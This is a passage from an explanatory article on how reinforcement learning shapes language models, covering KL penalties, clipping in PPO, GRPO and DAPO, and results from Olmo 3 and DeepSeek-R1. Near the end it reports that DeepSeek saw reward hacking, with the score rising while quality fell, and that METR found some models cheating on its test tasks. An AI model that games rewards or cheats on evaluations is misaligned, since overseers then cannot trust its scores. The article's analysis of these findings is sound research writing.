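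Without a penalty against a fixed reference, nothing in the training recipe counteracts this random drift. They propose a conditional KL penalty that limits drift only among the correct answers, so the model can still become more accurate. How much the drift matters in practice probably depends on how long training lasts. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety.

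### Clipped and limited updates

PPO, the older algorithm behind much of RLHF, and GRPO both limit how much a single round of training can change the model. They compare each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the sample. Once the ratio passes a limit, commonly 1.2 for increases, the objective does not improve if the ratio moves further in the same direction. This clipping is a soft limit, because updates that raise the probabilities of other tokens can still push a token's ratio past it.

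Clipping limits increases in probability far more for rare tokens than for common ones. In an example from *DAPO*, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. The developers suspected that this favoured what the model already did. In their early runs, entropy fell quickly, and the answers to some questions became nearly identical. When they loosened the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's previous probability, rare tokens had more room to rise and entropy stayed higher.

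Like a moving reference, clipping limits how fast the model can change. If a token's probability can grow by a factor of 1.28 per round, it can go from 1% to 90% in 19 rounds. DeepSeek-R1's first stage of reinforcement learning allowed a factor of 11, so the same change could take two rounds. DeepSeek reports that a lower limit cut off the learning signal for many tokens and made the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable.

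The length of training also matters, and may restrain models more than anything else. But developers usually stop because of cost. Olmo 3's developers first trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then extended the run to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1. They reported that performance was still improving when they stopped for lack of computing power. If cost is what ends training, this limit will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

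### What the examples and the reward teach

Developers can also teach moderate conduct directly. About 4% of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model come from datasets on safety, such as how to respond to harmful requests. The model scored 65.8 on the developers' safety tests after SFT, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. The last stage had no KL penalty, and none of its prompt sets was specifically about safety. At least on these tests, training without the penalty didn't undo what the model had learned from the examples.

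The same tests suggest that a model can reason well without behaving safely. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Olmo 3 Think, scored between 94.5 and 95.2 on a standard set of maths problems, but their safety scores were 30.3, 31.6, 70.7 and 82.9. Differences in training data are a likely cause of the safety gap, though the models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

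The reward can also restrain a model. In Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning, a fifth of the prompts are general chat, and another language model grades the answers to these from 0 to 1. This rewards the model for continuing to write acceptable ordinary replies while it learns maths and code. But the grader has flaws that a policy can learn to exploit.

DeepSeek found that training for longer on a reward model's preferences in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises while real quality falls. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on competitive programming problems declined, despite the KL penalty. To limit this, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

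DeepSeek-R1's developers also used the reward to reduce language mixing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a chain of reasoning, despite its KL penalty. For R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency got steadily worse without this reward and stayed stable with it. Maths accuracy hardly changed, and coding accuracy fell slightly. The extra reward worked because the developers had noticed the problem and could measure it, which they can't do for every way a model might drift.

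### Signs of an optimized policy

The best-documented change under heavy reinforcement learning is in the text that a model writes before its answer. As DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The developers found that ten words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

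Some of this increase may come from longer answers. If the developers counted words without adjusting for answer length, longer reasoning alone would raise the count. They also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, about when "wait" became common, and report that both length and accuracy jumped then.

The reasoning had moved away from polished mathematical writing, but the counts also don't show whether it had moved outside the range of things people write. People who think aloud interrupt themselves, and bilingual people switch languages. The developers didn't compare the reasoning with transcripts of people solving problems or measure its KL divergence from the base model. They do describe R1-Zero's writing as hard to read. The reward depended only on the final answer and the layout, so it didn't favour readable prose.

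More worryingly, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that some models cheat on its test tasks. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When a model cheats, the estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts.

We would expect a policy that pursues the score to cheat, and cheating is hard to explain as the Assistant character becoming more sharply defined. But people cheat on tests too, so showing that the behaviour is inhuman would require a comparison with skilled people given the same tasks and the same opportunities to cheat. When a closed model cheats, we also can't tell whether a KL penalty failed or was absent, because the companies don't publish those settings.
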